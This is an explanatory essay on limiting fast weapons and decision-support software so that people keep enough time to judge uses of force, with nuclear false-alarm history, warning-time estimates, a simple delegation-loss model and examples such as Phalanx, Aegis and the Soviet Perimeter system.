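# Restricting speed-enhancing capabilities to keep meaningful human control feasible

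## What does it mean to restrict speed instead of automation?

Restricting speed-enhancing capabilities is an approach to arms control that tries to keep people in charge of the use of force by protecting the time they need to decide. A missile that arrives minutes after launch, or software that proposes targets faster than anyone can check them, pushes a military towards letting machines decide. Most proposals for governing military AI would restrict automation directly, by forbidding weapons from choosing targets on their own or requiring a person to approve each attack. A government could instead limit the capabilities that create the time pressure, or do both.

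Diplomacy still concentrates on automation. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have debated them at the United Nations since 2013, but a UN conference in November 2026 fell short of a treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In a statement that same month, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase used throughout the debate.

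### Human control and the time it takes

Meaningful human control means that a person understands the situation well enough, and has enough time and authority, to decide on or stop a use of force. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) credits the campaign group Article 36 with distinguishing this from perfunctory control, in which someone approves an attack without being able to judge it. One reason to involve a person is as a fail-safe, to catch the machine's mistakes before the weapon is fired. That person must be free to refuse the attack, and needs time to check what the machine reports and think through what the attack would do.

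Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it. An approver who is too slow holds up the attack, and the unit may lose the fight, while a supervisor who is too slow lets the attack go ahead without any human judgement. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that shrinking reaction times threaten to make the person a liability in either position, and gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence.

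The usual response to that problem is to delegate the decision to a machine in advance, so that no person decides on the particular case. People can also lose control without delegating the decision. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Its users are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and tight deadlines make this more likely.

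### Three capabilities that shorten the time

Decision time is the time left for human judgement after detection, assessment, communication and execution. A speed-enhancing capability is any weapon, sensor, software or posture that shortens decision time for its owner or an opponent. A capability can do this without moving fast. For example, a slow drone that radar doesn't detect until it is close can leave a defender less time than a fast missile detected at launch.

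The plainest example is a missile with a short flight. Klare (2019), in *An 'Arms Race in Speed'*, described hypersonic glide vehicles, which ride a rocket to the edge of the atmosphere, then separate and glide towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound, manoeuvring as they go. Warheads on intercontinental missiles already fly that fast, but Klare worried about the use of manoeuvrable weapons in regional wars, where they would arrive ten minutes or less after launch. In that time the defender has to work out what is coming, what it will hit and whether it carries a nuclear warhead, and may well assume the worst.

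A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate among themselves. The US Defense Department demonstrated one with 103 small aircraft in October 2016. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined two hostile swarms close together during a political crisis. Each side's software would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, by dodging or shooting back before that side lost its drones. A glint of sunlight that looked like a rocket flame could trigger such a response.

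Targeting software can leave its own users with less time to review each target. Amoroso and colleagues discuss the systems that Israeli forces reportedly used to pick bombing targets in Gaza, drawing on reports in the magazines +972 and Local Call that rely on anonymous military sources. According to those sources, automation raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was male. No enemy weapon imposed this limit; the sources said that commanders judged staff by the number of targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity of time, in contrast to the inherent scarcity of a nuclear warning, where the missile's flight time sets the limit. A treaty limiting an opponent's missiles would therefore not give more time to an officer whose own headquarters sets the pace.

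### Removing the reasons for haste

The idea that weapons can force their owners to make rushed decisions is much older than military AI. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling complained that recent weapons had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions", and he thought they had also increased the advantage of starting a war. His essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in 2005), treats the two problems together because a country that would gain by attacking first takes a risk by waiting.

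Morton Halperin, who wrote a book with Schelling, explained the mechanism in a December 1961 talk to a student group, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat of War, Halperin Asserts* (1961). Bombers are vulnerable until they leave the ground, so a country that hesitates may lose them. When something suspicious appears on its radar, even if it is only a flock of geese, the country has to assume an attack and launch its own. Even if it knows the alarm was an accident, it might still feel bound to strike, because the other side will expect retaliation and may attack to prevent it.

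With missiles, this logic leads to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The policy saves the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it requires acting on a report that may be false. Schelling and Halperin wanted crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. If both countries can absorb an attack and still answer it, neither has to hurry, and both have time to check a doubtful alarm. Halperin called for invulnerable, slow-reacting forces on both sides and thought they were probably a safer defence against war than total disarmament.

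Their book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), made this a general programme. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) lists its three aims: to avoid wars that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. None of these aims requires fewer weapons. Schelling was willing to count a larger submarine fleet as arms control because submarines are hard to destroy, which reduces the pressure to fire quickly.

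Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, questions how far this history can guide policy on new technologies. In July 1961, during the confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how nuclear weapons might be used there. Their purpose, he wrote, would be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy". Schelling wanted forces that could wait, but he was also advising Kennedy on how to frighten an opponent with the danger of losing control. According to Gavin, both ideas shaped American strategy. If he is right, some governments will resist limits on speed because they want fast weapons partly for the pressure they put on an opponent.

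### An arms race in speed

Writers on autonomous weapons returned to the theme in the 2010s. In 2016, Altmann and Sauer warned in *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"* that two automated forces reacting to each other could escalate in ways nobody had been able to test beforehand. Their longer 2017 article described militaries automating to react sooner than their rivals. It quoted Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said the United States would delegate authority only "in things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

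In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security compared the danger to stock-market crashes. Trading algorithms have sent prices tumbling within minutes, and regulators now use circuit breakers that suspend trading when a price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such device. Scharre also reported that Chinese military academics were speculating about a "battlefield singularity", at which combat outpaces human decisions. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) also warns about cyberattacks and automated command systems, either of which might lead a government to use nuclear weapons prematurely.

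The sources disagree about how speed and autonomy are causally related. Altmann and Sauer see autonomy as the source of speed, because removing the human also removes the delay, so a ban on autonomous weapons would slow the battle down. In Klare's 2019 article, speed comes first. Fast missiles leave leaders too few minutes to judge an attack, which tempts them to let AI do it. Horowitz's talk *When Speed Kills* treats operational speed and reduced human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons, a useful distinction because a weapon can have either without the other. Both causal accounts probably hold in some situations, but the argument for restricting speed depends on Klare's.

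### The argument and what would test it

Set out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. Some capabilities shorten the time in which a person must decide on a use of force.
2. Short decision time makes delegation attractive, or makes human approval empty.
3. Rules on automation then come under pressure, because a government that obeys them expects to lose to one that does not.
4. Restricting the capabilities that shorten decision time therefore protects human control at its source.

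Researchers can test much of the claim about shortened time by comparing how long people take to judge an attack with how long a given weapon leaves them. The claim fails for a weapon if people would still have too little time without it. A long-range nuclear missile already allows less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, so banning gliders over the same distance might add very little time. Some capabilities are also hard to classify. Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning expect it to recognise launches sooner and so give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system will occasionally make mistakes, that a false alarm could be catastrophic, and that checking the output may use up all the minutes gained.

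The claim that time pressure leads militaries to automate is historical, and it gains support if they automated decisions that people had no time to make and kept people in charge of the others. Ship and base defences fit that pattern, since some can fire without a human decision because an incoming missile or mortar shell leaves no time for one. But militaries also automate because autonomous systems need fewer personnel and do not depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and limiting speed would not remove those reasons. The Cold War's false alarms also suggest that a short deadline does not always prevent people from using their judgement, since those on duty had minutes in some cases and still doubted the warning.

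Work's remark shows that a senior official expected pressure on the rules. A state that accepted a limit on automation and dropped it when a rival became faster would be stronger evidence of that pressure. States that kept such a limit even though it made them noticeably slower to react would be evidence against it. Altmann and Sauer offer the 1995 prohibition of blinding laser weapons as a model for a ban, but it is a poor test of this pressure, because giving up such lasers does not make an army slower to react.

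Even if speed undermines human control, restricting it helps only if governments can agree on the restriction, cheating can be detected, and other weapons do not create the same time pressure. The record of treaties on destabilising weapons bears on all three conditions, as does breakout time, which is how long a party needs to regain a restricted capability once it decides to cheat or withdraw. Schelling observed in 1960 that detailed limits also go out of date quickly. A satellite that reassures both sides by providing early warning may, a year later, look like a targeting aid for a surprise attack. And the more narrowly negotiators define a ban, the more likely it is to favour one side.

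### Four things a rule can limit

"Restricting speed" can mean several quite different rules. Suppose one country deploys missiles that can reach its neighbour's command bunker in ten minutes, and the neighbour installs software to identify an attack and recommend a response.

A rule on the fast capability would limit the missiles. Klare suggested a moratorium on flight tests and, beyond that, a cap on numbers or a ban on deployment. Such a rule would burden the country with the missiles and benefit the people in the bunker. Missiles are at least physical objects that other states can try to count. Restricting targeting software in the same way would require finding and limiting something that a state can copy in moments.

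A country's posture, meaning how it bases its forces and how ready it keeps them, can make speed necessary, and it can be changed separately from the speed of the weapons. The neighbour could move its weapons to submarines and its commanders to several sites, so that losing one bunker would no longer decide the war. It could also de-alert its nuclear forces, changing them physically or procedurally so that launching them takes hours or days instead of minutes. The missiles would still arrive in ten minutes, but much less would depend on those minutes. Schelling thought that a country might sensibly make such changes alone and hope others would imitate it, because he doubted that diplomats could ever write a detailed treaty on which forces count as stabilising.

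A rule on the automated decision would let the neighbour keep its software but not let the software order the response. Altmann and Sauer favour a ban of this kind but acknowledge that it would be hard to check. A remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside and differ by one checkbox on a screen, which the owner could switch back minutes after an inspection. Such a rule also would not lengthen the ten minutes.

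The last possibility is a minimum decision window, a rule that a set time must pass between a machine's recommendation and the action it recommends. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review, proposes structured delays for particularly high-risk decisions, and Amoroso and colleagues want military software designed to slow its users down where the stakes are high. Such a rule suits the situation the sources in Gaza described, where the pressure came from within the user's own command. It is harder to keep in the bunker, because a five-minute window would take up half the missile's flight. A commander who believes that waiting means destruction has a strong reason to skip the window, unless the country faces fewer missiles or its forces could survive an attack.

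## How much time does a human decision need, and how much is there?

Subtraction gives the decision time in any particular case:

decision time = total warning − detection − assessment − briefing − execution

In a missile attack, the leader has only part of the missile's flight time to decide how to respond. Sensors take time to detect the launch, and someone must judge whether the signal is real. Officers then have to reach the leader and explain the options. After the leader decides, crews need time to carry out the order before the attack arrives. If these steps take a fixed number of minutes, a missile that arrives one minute sooner leaves the leader one minute less to decide.

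### The minutes in a nuclear warning

The best-documented example is a Russian attack on the United States with land-based missiles. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how a warning would reach the president. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, runs the warning system. When one kind of sensor, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch, reports a possible attack, NORAD officers hold a "missile display conference" to check the report. If a second kind of sensor, usually radar, confirms it, they hold a "threat assessment conference". A "missile attack conference", which includes the president, follows only if NORAD has high confidence in the report.

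Brown and Lewis write in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that incoming missiles would arrive in less than 30 minutes. US crews need two minutes to launch missiles from silos and twelve to launch them from submarines. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) give upper limits of five and fifteen minutes in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*. Suppose NORAD takes three minutes to report and the president's briefing lasts 30 seconds. That leaves 30 − 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 24.5 minutes to decide whether to launch the silo missiles. Yet Brown and Lewis cite an estimate that the president would have twelve minutes at most.

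Execution probably accounts for part of the gap. A 1975 RAND Corporation study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), found that missiles would need about seven minutes from the president's decision to reach high altitude, so completing a two-minute launch sequence does not by itself get them clear of the attack. The rest of the gap presumably goes on detecting the launch, finding the president and his advisers, and keeping some margin for error. The twelve minutes for submarines matter less than they seem, because a submarine hidden at sea would survive the attack and could fire much later. The deadline exists because the attack could destroy the missiles in their silos, kill the president or cut his communications.

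Other estimates are lower. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have ten minutes at most. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best, because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the missiles' flight time. Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s and later defence secretary, gives three to seven minutes in his memoirs. Nobody outside government can measure these intervals, and the estimates differ mainly in how much time they allow for the other steps.

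That difference becomes decisive if the flight time halves and the other steps take as long as before.

| Time the other steps take | Decision time in a 30-minute flight | Decision time in a 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 minutes (the illustration above) | 24.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 18 minutes (to match the twelve-minute estimate) | 12 minutes | None: 3 minutes short |
| 27 to 28 minutes (to match Lewis's estimate) | 2 to 3 minutes | None: 12 to 13 minutes short |

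If the other steps take more than half of the original flight time, halving the flight time leaves the president no time to decide. A government could try to save time elsewhere, most easily by acting on one kind of sensor without waiting for the second, which is there to catch the first one's mistakes. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their article, give central estimates for the United States of 20 minutes of decision time with one kind of sensor and 15 with two, so skipping the second would save about five minutes.

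Decades ago, submarines near the coast already ended the Cold War's half-hour of warning, which Carrey, in *Speed Over Certainty*, fears hypersonic weapons could end. For a missile fired from such a submarine, the same central estimates of the time available are about three minutes with one kind of sensor and effectively zero with two. Russia's are effectively zero in both cases. A ban on hypersonic missiles would therefore not restore the half-hour unless submarines also stayed far from the coast.

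Better sensors can lengthen warning time even if the missiles don't change. In the early 1960s, US radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. Satellites a decade later gave 25 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). That gain was about as large as the loss from halving the missiles' flight time.

### What a shorter deadline does to false alarms

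Losing half the available time can more than double the danger. Suppose that alarms arrive at an average rate of r a year, and that officers take m minutes on average to establish that an alarm is false. Suppose too that these times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an open alarm has the same chance of ending in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The share still open after t minutes is then exp(−t/m), and the expected number of alarms that reach the deadline unresolved is:

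unresolved alarms per year = r · exp(−t/m)

This example uses illustrative inputs of three alarms a year and an average of four minutes to resolve one. If officers have twelve minutes from the start of the alarm, the formula gives 3 · exp(−3), or about 0.15 unresolved alarms a year, roughly one every seven years. If they have six minutes, it gives 3 · exp(−1.5), or about 0.67, which is one every 18 months. Halving the deadline makes unresolved alarms about four and a half times as frequent. To cancel that effect, engineers would have to cut alarms from three a year to 0.67, or officers would have to resolve them in two minutes on average instead of four.

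Published models apply the same reasoning in more detail. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) drew on NORAD's records of false alarms and concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, about half of all lengthy crises would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They recommended dismantling weapons with short flight times, an early argument for restricting speed itself.

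The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. In her thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), US Navy lieutenant Marsh criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference. NORAD also recorded ordinary Soviet test launches, so the number of conferences rose when the Soviets tested more missiles or when sensors improved. Marsh also rejected the assumption that an unresolved alarm leads automatically to retaliation. In her own model, accidental war was still significantly more likely under launch on warning than under a stricter policy she called launch under attack.

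Barrett and colleagues kept the exponential formula and added some of what Marsh had found missing. In their model, a leader may refuse to launch, and US-Russian crises are rare, with one every 50 years as the likeliest rate. They assumed that officers take between one and six minutes on average to resolve an alarm, most likely 3.5. They took the number of alarms from the US record for 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year but no more than two threat assessment conferences.

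With their central values in the formula, the number of alarms still unresolved at the deadline depends heavily on how much time officers have. At 149 display conferences a year, the median of the seven annual counts, a 30-day crisis would bring about twelve. If the apparent attack came from land-based missiles and officers had 20 minutes, on average about 0.04 alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. If it came from submarines and they had a little over three minutes, about five would be.

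The full model gives a median yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war of 0.9 per cent if leaders might believe a false alarm in calm times, and 0.3 per cent if they would believe one only in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues then modelled both countries keeping their submarines so far from each other's coasts that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones, and the medians fell to 0.3 and 0.03 per cent. Even if only one country moved its submarines, the risk fell by almost half or more.

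This directly supports the idea that restricting short-flight weapons makes mistakes less likely, but much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from Wallace and colleagues, so the two models are not independent. They had no data on how often leaders launch in response to a convincing false alarm in a crisis, and let the probability take any value from zero to one. For the version that includes calm times, their 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 per cent to 7 per cent a year. They advise readers to trust the trends more than the values, and the useful trend is that more time means fewer unresolved alarms under any plausible inputs.

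### How people resolved real alarms

False alarms during and after the Cold War show how officers used the minutes they had. The main records of the US cases are memos to President Carter from his defence secretary, Harold Brown. Odom forwarded the first in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) covers the following year. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) reconstructs the Soviet and Russian cases, for which almost no documents exist.

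| Alarm | Cause | Time to resolve | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A simulated attack appeared on live displays | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 28 May 1980, United States | A faulty component in a NORAD computer | 6 seconds | Staff recognised the anomaly at once |
| 3 June 1980, United States | The same component | The incident lasted about 30 minutes | Warning sensors showed nothing unusual |
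| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellite software misread difficult lighting | Podvig gives no figure | The satellite picture showed no launch, and so small an attack seemed implausible |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | A Norwegian research rocket | Podvig gives no figure | Unclear; operators had probably not received Norway's notice |

In 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, while its normally functioning radars detected none. Officers at two other command posts noticed such contradictions within a minute because they received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD's computer. According to Brown, the threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. NORAD reached its own conclusion in eight minutes, according to a later National Security Archive posting. Either way, the alarm ended during assessment and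 never reached the president. A five-minute missile flight would have forced a decision before the check was complete.

A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent out messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed two missiles and later 200. After the alarm on 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise the error, but when it recurred three days later, the new software didn't immediately identify it. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained the second alarm without a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews started their engines.

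One of these alarms nearly reached the president. According to Gates, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive links this story to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

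Officers in these cases could take reversible precautions. In 1979 they sent up fighters and the president's airborne command post, and in 1980 they had bomber crews start their engines. These steps protected the forces while the checks continued, so nobody had to choose immediately between launching missiles and doing nothing. But the other side may see such precautions and mistake them for preparations to attack.

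The 3 June alarm also shows a weakness in the exponential model. If alarms last four minutes on average, only about one in 1,800 should last at least half an hour, which at three alarms a year means one every 600 years. The officers may have settled their doubts before the incident ended, but a few alarms probably take far longer to resolve than the model predicts. A few extra minutes would help less with these alarms than with ordinary ones.

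Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in the Soviet case of 1983, judged the alarm false although his crew had found no equipment malfunction. He knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and he did not expect the United States to start a war with a handful of missiles. Podvig argues that the danger was smaller than it is usually made out to be. Soviet procedure did not call for launching on a warning alone. The leadership could first issue a "preliminary command" that made the forces able to receive a launch order, and would then normally wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had adopted this approach partly because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. Waiting gave officers more time than any sensor could have, but it required missiles that could survive an attack.

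Podvig also thinks that the poor reliability of Soviet equipment helped, because operators had learned to doubt it. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. If Podvig is right, operators of a more accurate warning system may be slower to suspect an error because they will see fewer of them.

The 1995 case is the most disputed. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin only after the event. In their model, Barrett and colleagues treat 1995 as the only known occasion when a false alarm reached a leader for a decision, so if Podvig is right, the model has no such case.

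### Decisions in seconds

Air defence and close combat leave only seconds for the same steps. Research on self-driving cars gives a rough idea of the minimum time a person needs, because a driver who is handed back control must quickly work out what is happening on the road. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), summarises the findings: people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds but gains little after that.

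The essay explains the limit with a standard account of situational awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means, and then projects what will happen next. Each stage depends on the one before. ARI reports no sample sizes or individual results, and driving is an imperfect comparison. A driver can look at the road and often respond safely by braking, whereas an air-defence operator sees symbols on a screen, and both firing and holding fire can kill. Three to seven seconds is therefore more plausibly a lower limit than the time an operator needs.

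ARI gives no measurements of how much tight deadlines worsen automation bias. The effect is plausible because accepting a recommendation takes almost no time, while checking it means finding other evidence to compare it with. But more time makes a check possible without ensuring that it happens. The Israeli officers reportedly had 20 seconds per bombing target, nearly three times as long as drivers seem to need, but they still checked very little. Judging whether a man is a combatant, and who else is in the building, takes far longer than noticing a car in the next lane.

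In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a hostile missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. As in the formula at the start of this section, the computer's classification and the interceptor's flight took up part of that time. This left the operator even less time for judgement and, in ARI's view, made them effectively a witness, although they were formally in control.

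ARI uses the case to support a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and an attack, but concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircraft. More time could have helped only if the operator also had something to check the mistaken classification against, such as another radar's track or information from a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were flying.

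### What more time does not cure

The nuclear alarms also suggest that when a warning system shows false data, a separate source of information helps more than a longer deadline. Officers in 1979 resolved their alarm quickly because some of them could see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty display. If every command post had relied on NORAD's computer alone, another ten minutes might only have shown them more false missiles.

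A crisis can also change what the same evidence means. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD gave intelligence about an enemy's intentions the same weight as satellites and radar, and that any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false signal from satellites or radar could be enough to produce that warning. NORAD was even prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly criticizes the official confidence that followed the alarms of 1979 and 1980. He argues that if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, officials might have been jumpier and gone further than starting engines.

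More time also does not improve a bad set of options. In 1979 William Odom, the White House aide who forwarded Brown's memo, argued against any plan to launch missiles under attack. He thought that the warning systems could not reliably show whether US missile silos were the target, and that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Both objections would have applied whether the president had five minutes or 20.

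Another critique from the Carter administration was that a president could decide within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Brown and Lewis turn this into a proposal that the president direct the military to plan on waiting days or longer before any nuclear retaliation, and to prepare new options suited to the situation. Some forces could stay on alert, so this differs from de-alerting. Incoming missiles would still arrive in 30 minutes, but the president could use the following days to establish who had fired them, and how many, before deciding how to respond.

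## Do faster weapons force militaries to automate?

People judge worse under short deadlines, but a military need not respond by handing the decision to a machine. It can accept the worse judgement, arrange its forces so that waiting is less dangerous, or authorise a more junior officer who could act sooner. The argument for restricting speed assumes that militaries will usually automate instead. Whether they should automate a given decision depends on how often the person and the machine would each be wrong, and on how much harm their mistakes would do.

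### A rule for delegating

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures in a system. They compare expected losses, using how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is to begin with, and what each error costs. The same comparison works for a weapon if a miss includes firing too late and a false alarm means firing at something harmless:

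expected loss = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × wrong-shot rate × cost of a wrong shot

Here p is the chance that the attack is real. Under the delegation rule, the military hands the decision to the machine when the person's expected loss exceeds the machine's. A shorter deadline raises the person's miss rate but barely changes the machine's.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a ship's radar picks up a fast object that is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly aircraft. A missile that gets through does 100 units of harm. An automated system misses 2 per cent of missiles and fires at 10 per cent of friendly aircraft. An operator with 60 seconds to decide misses 4 per cent of missiles and fires at 2 per cent of friendly aircraft. With only 5 seconds, the operator acts too late against 60 per cent of missiles but still fires at only 2 per cent of friendly aircraft.

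| Who decides | Expected loss if a wrong shot costs 100 | Expected loss if a wrong shot costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with 60 seconds | 3 | 22 |
| Operator with 5 seconds | 31 | 50 |
| Operator with no time, who never fires | 50 | 50 |
| Machine | 6 | 101 |

If a wrong shot counts as a loss of 100, the operator is the better choice given 60 seconds (an expected loss of 3, against 6 for the machine), but the machine is much better given 5 seconds (6 against 31). If a wrong shot counts as a loss of 2,000, perhaps because it could start a war, the machine's expected loss is 101, about twice that of an operator who never fires, so the person should stay in charge at any speed. With these error rates, the machine does worse than never firing once the loss from a wrong shot exceeds 980.

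The second result assumes that an operator who runs out of time holds fire. An operator with automation bias might instead approve whatever the machine recommends. With 5 seconds, such an operator would combine the machine's errors with human delay, firing at 10 per cent of friendly aircraft and still responding too late to most missiles. The expected loss would be 130, which is worse than for the machine alone.

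Under the same rule, extending the time to decide from 5 seconds to 60 returns the decision to the operator when the harm from a wrong shot is set at 100. When the harm is set at 2,000, the operator should decide even with only 5 seconds, and more time just improves the decision. A military can also reduce the damage from a miss, for instance with armour or forces that can survive an attack, which weakens the case for delegating without slowing any weapon.

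### Weapons that leave only seconds

Ship defence comes closest to the first example. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles, so a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect one flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. The Phalanx gun engages at roughly 1.5 kilometres, which leaves it five seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the faster one.

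A ban on supersonic anti-ship missiles would therefore triple the time officers have to approve the launch of the ship's longer-range interceptors. The gun would still have to fire automatically, so the crew's only decision would be whether to switch it to automatic beforehand.

That decision can go wrong either way. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, although both crew members survived.

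Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, lets the crew choose how much to delegate. In its manual and semi-automatic modes, a person decides whether to fire. In its most automatic mode, it launches interceptors at any object that meets criteria the crew set in advance, such as speed, height and direction, unless someone stops it. The worst mistake by an Aegis ship happened with a person in charge. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

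Tank crews have even less time. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy detect an incoming rocket by radar and destroy it just before it hits. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres arrives in about half a second, too soon for a person to approve the shot. Counter-rocket guns, including a land version of the Phalanx that the United States sent to Iraq in 2005, defend bases against mortar shells and rockets that are in the air for perhaps 20 or 30 seconds. The system needs part of that time to detect the projectile and work out where it will land.

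These defences support the idea that militaries automate when people cannot act in time. They give much less support to restricting fast weapons, because mortars and rocket-propelled grenades are old, cheap and fairly slow. They leave little time to respond because they are fired from close range. It also matters that errors are likely to do little harm, since most of the objects these defences shoot at carry no people, and the counter-rocket gun's shells destroy themselves in the air to protect anyone below. The Yugiri accident and the Patriot's destruction of the British Tornado happened where friendly aircraft were in the same airspace as the targets, so a wrong shot could do much more harm.

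### Perimeter and the fear of losing Moscow

Nuclear retaliation resembles the second example, because a mistaken launch could do more harm than any delay. The Soviet Union nevertheless automated much of the process. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a system for ordering a counter-attack after the leaders in Moscow have died, and Russia still operates it.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it. In a crisis, the General Staff would activate a radio station by sending it part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Instruments there detected whether the station had lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons had exploded nearby. If both had happened, the station would transmit a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile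 fields for half an hour and broadcast the order directly to the missiles, bypassing the local crews. The Soviets rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked a relay rocket and, 40 minutes later, the long-range missile it had triggered.

The dates do not fit well with the common explanation that the Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to the Pershing II. Soviet leaders feared that this accurate American missile, stationed in West Germany, could kill them within minutes. FAS's *Pershing 2* gives the dates for the missile.

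| Date | Perimeter | Pershing II |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Soviet authorities approve the project | The Pentagon authorises advanced development in March |
| 1977 | In development | First test firing in November |
| 1979 | In development | NATO approves deployment in December |
| 1983 | In development | The first unit in Europe receives its equipment in December |
| 1984 | Full exercise in November | The first battalion completes its deployment in June |
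| 1985 | Enters service | The whole force becomes operational in December |

West Hawaii Today (2012) also puts Perimeter's entry into service in 1985, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry. Whichever date is right, the Soviets approved Perimeter three years before the first Pershing II test and nine years before the missile reached Europe. Pershing II is therefore very unlikely to have caused them to start the project.

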